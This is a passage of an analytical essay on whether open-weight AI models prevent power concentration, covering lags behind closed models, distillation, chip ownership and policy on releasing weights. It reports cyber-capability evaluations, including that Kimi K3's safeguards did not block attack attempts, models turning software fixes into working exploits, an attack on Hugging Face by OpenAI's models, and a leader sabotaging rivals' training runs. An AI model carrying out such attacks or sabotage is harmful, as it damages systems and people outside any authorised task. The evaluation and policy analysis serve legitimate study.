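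A week after the launch, the British and American testers jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best US models achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while K3 never achieved it. In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best US models. K3 was still dangerous, since it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten and its safeguards did not block the attempts. The testers call these results preliminary, and their overall hacking score for K3 comes from a single benchmark.

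The two kinds of test also measure somewhat different things. The government testers switched off the safeguards on the US models, so their results show what the models' owners can do with them. Mozilla notes that Artificial Analysis scores Fable 5 and Sol as customers get them, with fallbacks for some requests. Customers need those scores to choose a model, but the government results are more relevant to dominance.

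K3's scores probably overstated its ability, even for ordinary work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that K3 may beat Fable 5 on the benchmarks they selected, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six.

### How followers catch up

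Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading laboratory finds a new way to make models more useful and releases a product based on it, and other developers then work out what the laboratory did and copy it. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took in each to match the closed model that began it. Open models took eight and a half months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the era of models that reason at length before answering in September 2024, and five to six months to catch up in the era of models that work as agents. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era.

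This is evidence that copying is getting faster, though three eras are too few to support a firm forecast. It also doesn't mean that the lag halves, because by the time an open model matches the first closed model of an era, the leaders have released better ones. According to the same authors, OpenAI and Anthropic together now release a new model every 51 days on average, down from every 213 days in the first era, so followers can copy each model faster and still stay about as far behind.

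Distillation makes copying a model cheaper, because training on another model's answers is easier than discovering from scratch how to produce good ones. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's outputs.

Dario Amodei thinks distillation can bring followers to within months of the frontier but not level with it. This seems right for distillation alone, because the better model has to exist and answer questions before anyone can learn from it. A follower could still overtake the leader with ideas of its own.

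Distillation may also explain K3's uneven results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer who trained on Claude's answers would collect many examples of programming and few of serious attacks. That is plausible but unproven, and filters don't stop a developer from teaching a model to hack in other ways. A month after K3, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten both Fable 5 and Sol on a test of finding known software flaws. (This is the same GLM-5.3 that Barry later put six to seven months behind on a wider set of tests.)

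Distillation can do little to prevent a monopoly if a company keeps its model to itself, because outsiders need access to the model to distil it. Followers would have to rely on published research, leaks, people who change jobs, or their own discoveries. Distillation therefore helps least in the case Zuckerberg calls most dangerous, where a laboratory trains a powerful model and doesn't release it.

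### Models that the measurements leave out

Every lag above is measured from a closed model's release, but its developer had the model earlier. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before it released Fable. Adding that to a public lag of four months puts open models nearly eight months behind what Anthropic actually had. They note that such delays are not new, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. That earlier delay is a good reason to doubt that release delays explain the recent narrowing of the gap, but it also means that the older estimates of the lag were too short.

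In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected outside organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software before similar abilities spread. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in publicly disclosed software flaws afterwards, which suggests that the head start did some good. But Anthropic and its partners presumably knew of many flaws before anyone else, and everyone else had to trust them to report those flaws and not exploit them.

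Cryptography is a more serious case. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. They are withholding their methods and say there is no immediate threat to the public. No public index includes those models, so Raschka's 93-day figure doesn't measure how long open models will take to find the same weaknesses.

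Neither company was alone in having this ability, which fits Zuckerberg's hope that several laboratories will reach important stages at about the same time. However, both keep their best models closed. Competition between closed developers prevented a monopoly here, and open weights played no visible part.

Governments can also create exclusivity by order, as the US did when it restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Advocates of open models have a strong case here. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the restriction, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it could match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work. People who lost the best closed model could therefore use an open one a few months behind it, which is far better than having no capable model.

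That fallback depends on someone continuing to publish open models, and even Z.ai has become more careful. According to Axios, Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. By October Epoch was ranking it as the best open-weight model for hacking, so the delay was short. Such delays may get longer as models get more dangerous.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

A lag in months is a poor measure of power unless we also know how fast the leader is improving. Mowshowitz makes this point about K3, writing that the gap is fewer months than before "but the months are denser now". If the leader's capability doubles every *D* months and the follower is *L* months behind on the same path, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*).

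| Lag | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.12 times ahead | 1.29 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 1.26 times | 1.66 times | 4 times |
| 8 months | 1.59 times | 2.74 times | 16 times |

The middle column is the most realistic. It uses Mozilla's estimate for closed models, which is based on data from the evaluation group METR. METR measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla estimates that open models lag by about 4.4 months on this measure, so closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. This is a useful advantage, but it is hard to see how anyone could dominate the world with it.

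The right-hand column shows how the same lag could become dangerous. If AI systems take over most AI research and progress speeds up, followers could copy every advance within four months and still fall further behind in capability. But progress would have to speed up enormously, with capability doubling about every 18 days, for a four-month lead to produce the hundredfold efficiency gain that Zuckerberg worries about.

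Capability is not really a single quantity, though, and some advantages are all or nothing, such as the ability to break a particular cipher. A leader that is only 1.5 times ahead on average might be the only one able to do something that matters a great deal.

A lead becomes decisive only if the leader can turn its capability into a lasting position before open models catch up. Nobody has a good estimate of how long that would take, and it must depend heavily on the route. Taking over an industry or building a new kind of weapon requires factories, permits and people, which would normally take years, so open models that arrive four or even eight months later would be in time to matter. But a cyberattack can be over in days. Epoch found that GLM-5.3, which is not a frontier model, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

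Victims of a successful attack can disconnect their machines, repair them and retaliate, so the attack alone does not secure a lasting advantage. They may also be able to defend themselves with somewhat weaker AI. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used open-weight models when it fought off an attack by OpenAI's models in July. But a leader could use its months of advantage to slow its followers, for example by sabotaging their training runs. The lag measured in normal times would then not predict how long they would take to catch up.

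Zuckerberg has said both that competitors copy innovations within months and that a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". These remarks are compatible if he means commercially valuable, since a company with the best product for two months can win customers who stay after its rivals catch up. They are harder to reconcile if the first is meant to show that no one can gain lasting power from a lead. Most of the estimates above put the lag at more than two months, so by his own standard the leaders still have an incredibly valuable lead over open models.

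Anthropic's recent history shows how this can happen. Cloutier and colleagues report that Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 surpassed Opus 4.5, the model that began what they define as the agentic era, in 4.8 months. They also estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since it made its coding agent generally available in May 2025. Rivals copied the abilities but did not get that revenue, which Anthropic can spend on chips for its next models.

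## Does compute keep the advantage exclusive even when the weights are public?

Even if everyone could download the world's best model on the day its developer finished it, some actors would still have far more chips to run it on. Dario Amodei made this argument in August 2026, in a reply on X to the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that AI is "structurally a technology that tends to concentrate power", mainly because of the scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute and data. He granted that open weights help somewhat, but he thinks they mostly shift power towards whoever has the most chips, which he takes to be roughly the frontier laboratories and perhaps the hardware providers.

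Anthropic has a stake in this argument because it sells access to closed models, and open models compete with it on price. Kahn reported that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it would suit Anthropic if investors believed that free models can't threaten the leading companies. But the argument also implies that Anthropic is one of the few companies whose power people should worry about, which a company wouldn't usually want to advertise.

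A developer can use more chips to train the next frontier model, and anyone who has a model can use them to run more copies of it or let it reason for longer. Publishing the weights helps outsiders only a little with training, because they get the finished model but not the chips to run the experiments that lead to the next one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that such experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Open weights also let outsiders run the model without the developer's permission, but they still have to pay for the compute.

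### Who has the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world's total, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, though Epoch doubts that smuggling comes close to closing the gap.

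The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch's estimates of what the largest developers were using in December 2025 are in units of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
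| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

That adds up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total in operation at roughly 16 million, so these five used less than half of it. Amodei's claim that the frontier laboratories have the most chips was only partly true at the end of 2025, but it may become truer. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years. In Epoch's example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute between them and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. They would have about 80 percent within five years, if chip factories and investors could keep up.

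Even so, these figures describe a handful of large rivals, none of which was using much more than a tenth of the world's operating compute. The rivals also depend on each other. Anthropic rents chips from Google and agreed in 2026 to rent a whole data centre from xAI. For compute alone to give one company an exclusive advantage, that company would have to pull far ahead of its rivals, buy or seize their capacity, or find something like the hundredfold efficiency gain that Zuckerberg worries about. Amodei's argument is a good reason to expect a few companies to hold most of the power, but a weaker reason to expect a single company to hold it.

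The comparison with China also casts doubt on the claim that compute decides who can build the best models. The five American owners have about 14 times as much compute as all Chinese companies combined, yet the best Chinese open models are only months behind. Amodei attributes this to distillation. He may be right, but if so, scaling laws protect a leader's position less than he suggests, at least while the leader sells access to its models.

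### An earlier version of the argument

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West had made a broader case in "Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters" (*Nature*, 2024), which covered models, data, human labour and software frameworks as well as computing power. They accepted that open models let people inspect, reuse and extend a developer's work. But they concluded that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power, because a few companies still control most of what is needed to build and run large models. They added that those companies often use the language of openness to strengthen their own position.

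Ownership of chips has since become more concentrated, as Widder, Whittaker and West would have expected, and developers have become more secretive about data. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79 percent of downloads in 2022 to about 39 percent in 2025. But strong open models now come from Chinese companies with relatively few chips, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the big American companies control every necessary input. Distillation has also weakened the argument about data and labour, because a developer can take training examples from a rival's model instead of paying people to write them.

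### Same weights, different numbers of chips

If two actors hold the same weights but one has 100 times as many chips, that actor can run 100 times as many copies of the model. How much more it gets done depends on how well the copies work together, since they may duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. If output is proportional to the number of copies raised to some power *b*, an actor with *R* times the chips produces *R*ᵇ times as much.

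| How output grows with copies | Edge from 100 times the chips |
|---|---|
| In proportion (*b* = 1) | 100 times |
| With the square root (*b* = ½) | 10 times |
| With the fourth root (*b* = ¼) | 3.2 times |
| Not at all (*b* = 0) | None |

The square root is only an assumption, and *b* surely varies from task to task. For strategic advice, *b* is probably low. A president who wants to know how to split a hostile alliance might need one copy of an excellent model for an afternoon. A hundred more copies would produce mostly overlapping opinions, and no program can pick out the best one. Open weights therefore do a lot to equalise access to strategic advice, since the leader of a small country with the same model could get nearly the same advice.

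If advice kept improving the longer a model reasoned, an actor with more compute could get better advice from the same model, not just more of it. More compute also gives an advantage when the advice depends on a large amount of work, such as reading millions of intercepted messages.

Scale matters more in research and hacking, where people can often check results automatically and throw the failures away. If each attempt to break into a system has a 1 percent chance of success, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed. An attacker with more chips can also go after more targets at once.

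Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. A single agent would need about a century to do that much work. Someone with the same model and one hundredth of the chips could have run about 100 agents. They would have needed a year if progress were proportional to the number of agents, or about 37 days under the square-root rule. A smaller team might also have wasted less effort, so the example doesn't prove that the problem required 10,000 agents. Taking 37 days instead of about four would hardly matter for most mathematics, but it could matter a great deal if the agents were looking for a way to break a widely used cipher.

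### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that being able to download a model is far from being able to use it. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and AMD says the files take up about 1.56 terabytes. AMD reports that its engineers ran one instance on eight of its large data-centre chips, though they were only trying to get the model working, not to reach top speed. A deployment report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running it on 16 Nvidia chips of an older type. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that Moonshot itself recommends at least 64 chips.

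A university, a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could afford a setup at the lower end of that range, but a household couldn't. Serving the public takes far more computing capacity. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that within days of the launch Moonshot paused new subscriptions because demand exceeded its capacity. K3 was also the slowest of the six models Taboga compared, producing 33 tokens (pieces of text) per second against 73 for Claude Fable 5. So Moonshot had nearly caught up in model quality but could still get much less work out of its model.

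Most people who download models use ones much smaller than K3. Longpre and colleagues studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. The mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, and K3 is nearly 7,000 times larger than that. They interpret the difference between the mean and the median as growing inequality between a few users with plenty of compute and everyone else. That is probably part of the explanation, but many people download a small model because sorting documents or recognising images doesn't require a big one, and people who use a large open model through a hosting company don't download it.

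The same study also used downloads to measure how concentrated power is among developers of open models. Google, Meta and OpenAI once accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads but have since fallen to a marginal share, while independent developers and online communities gained. Concentration began to rise again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together took 14 percent of recent downloads. This gives some support to advocates of open models, since no company kept the lead. But downloads measure popularity, and a company whose models become less popular on Hugging Face can still have its data centres.

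### Renting, efficiency and price

Advocates can reply that nobody needs to own chips to use them. Lambda and CoreWeave, which rent out computing power, both offer ways to run K3, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the large American clouds all host open-weight models. A customer turned away by one host can take the same weights to another, whereas the developer of a closed model can cut a customer off everywhere. Being able to switch hosts protects customers against a single company, but less against the US government, which has legal power over most of the big hosts. Customers' budgets also still limit how much computing power they can rent.

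If a new technique halves the cost of running a model, an actor with 100 times the chips still has 100 times the capacity. Cheaper inference removes that advantage only when a task has a natural limit, so that the poorer actor can afford all the copies that would be useful. Some hacking may be getting close to that point. Commey cites AISI's estimates that a long run in a simulated network attack costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These estimates use advertised model prices and exclude the skilled people an attacker would also need, but at these prices a lack of chips would not hold a small attacker back.

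Open models do restrain prices. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that found open models cost 70 to 90 percent less than equally capable closed ones. Taboga estimates that the four leading US laboratories' closed models fell from 64 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in January 2025 to 23 percent in July 2026. OpenRouter is a poor sample, though, and Longpre and colleagues decided against using it because its users and selection of models are limited. Even as the four laboratories' share fell, their traffic there grew nearly fortyfold.

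Taboga concludes that open weights move profits around the industry without eliminating them. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, as cheaper models led people to use more AI and therefore more chips. This supports Amodei, because open models can take away a laboratory's power to charge high prices and still leave more money and influence with whoever supplies the compute.

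### Zuckerberg's plan to share out compute

Zuckerberg's answer is to build enough compute for everyone. PPC Land puts Meta's expected capital spending for 2026 at $130 billion to $145 billion. But he concedes in his essay that "there will always be a finite amount of compute", so someone has to decide how much each person gets. He wants a "significant majority" of compute to go on serving people's own goals, but doesn't define that share. For people who want to pay for more, he proposes a "dynamic auction mechanism", though PPC Land points out that he doesn't specify how it would work.

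Meta could remain dominant even if it gave away a large majority of its compute. Suppose its superintelligence unit gave 80 percent of the million chips it had at the end of 2025 to a billion users. Each person would get about 69 seconds of one chip's time a day, while Meta would keep 200,000 chips that it could direct at a single goal. Together, the users would have four times as much compute as Meta kept, but they have no way to combine it and no common purpose. Auctioning the compute would make their shares less equal, because a hedge fund or a ministry can outbid a school. Free access could still be very useful for advice, which may need little compute. But it would do little to check the company that runs the data centres, and Zuckerberg's 2024 argument relied on larger institutions using their extra compute to check smaller actors.

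### Whom withholding delays

Compute also affects whether publishing weights helps defenders more than attackers. In Commey's mathematical model of this choice, if a developer withholds the weights, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each find an adequate substitute after a random delay, by building, stealing or distilling one, or by waiting for a rival's release. Each group's chance of finding one is constant over time, at a rate λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. Withholding gives attackers longer access than defenders exactly when the attackers' λ is higher.

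In Commey's baseline, attackers wait an average of about 1.05 years for a substitute and defenders about 1.43. The probability of still having no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), where λ is 1 divided by the average wait. After one year, that probability is 39 percent for attackers and 50 percent for defenders, so releasing the AI model gives more new access to defenders than to attackers. But casual criminals, who could not have found a substitute, gain almost the full benefit of a release, and in many versions of Commey's model the harm they do outweighs the help to defenders.

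At the baseline values, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it later, though immediate release with safeguards does almost as well. Commey also tried 2,048 other combinations of values. Safeguarded release was best in 44 percent of them, defender-first release in 31 percent, permanent control in 18 percent and release with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. Commey chose the values as illustrations and did not estimate them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. With wider ranges of values, permanent control was best in 32 percent of cases.

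The baseline assumes that everyone can use published weights immediately, which K3's hardware needs make doubtful. Commey therefore also tested delays between release and effective use. Starting from the baseline, immediate release beat the defender-first policy only when defenders got the model working sooner than sophisticated attackers did. A hospital without chips or engineers would probably be slower than a state hacking agency. The advocates' argument that defenders get the same tools thus depends on somebody providing those defenders with computing power and help. (The model deals with attacks and defence. It has no separate account of one company coming to dominate the others.)

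### What could be done about compute

Amodei and Zuckerberg both support export controls on chips. In the July statement that Anthropic published, Amodei wrote that his main fear is an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than America's, whether or not its models are open. He said the most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trains in secret for the Chinese military. He argues that because of the scaling laws, China can't overtake the United States without American chips. But according to Commey, a US rule of January 2026 allowed exports of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 to eligible Chinese buyers, with case-by-case approval.

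Export controls make sense as a defence against Chinese dominance specifically, but they are counterproductive against monopoly in general because they increase the share of the world's compute that a few American companies own. They also restrict the developers who publish most of the strongest open models. Commey notes that controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it already has. People who support both open models and export controls, including Zuckerberg, are relying on American companies to replace any Chinese releases that the controls prevent.

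Domestically, Amodei wants to prevent dominance by regulating only the frontier firms. He says that SB 53, a Californian AI safety law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a threshold of $500 million. He also favours testing frontier models more strictly than weaker ones, and slowing the best models while others catch up. This would shorten a leader's lead more directly than publishing old models does, and it would put Anthropic at some disadvantage. However, a company whose training is slowed can use its chips for other work, such as running thousands more copies of the model it already has. Rules meant to prevent dominance would have to cover large-scale use inside the company as well as training and release.

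Public or shared compute, such as Konwinski's research commons, would address the inequality itself, but it is expensive. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, whereas Kahn reports that the British government has a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. A public programme of that size could not train a rival frontier model or match 10,000 agents for long, but it could run a few hundred copies of a strong open model for hospitals, courts, regulators and security teams that can't afford their own. That might be enough for advice and much defensive work.
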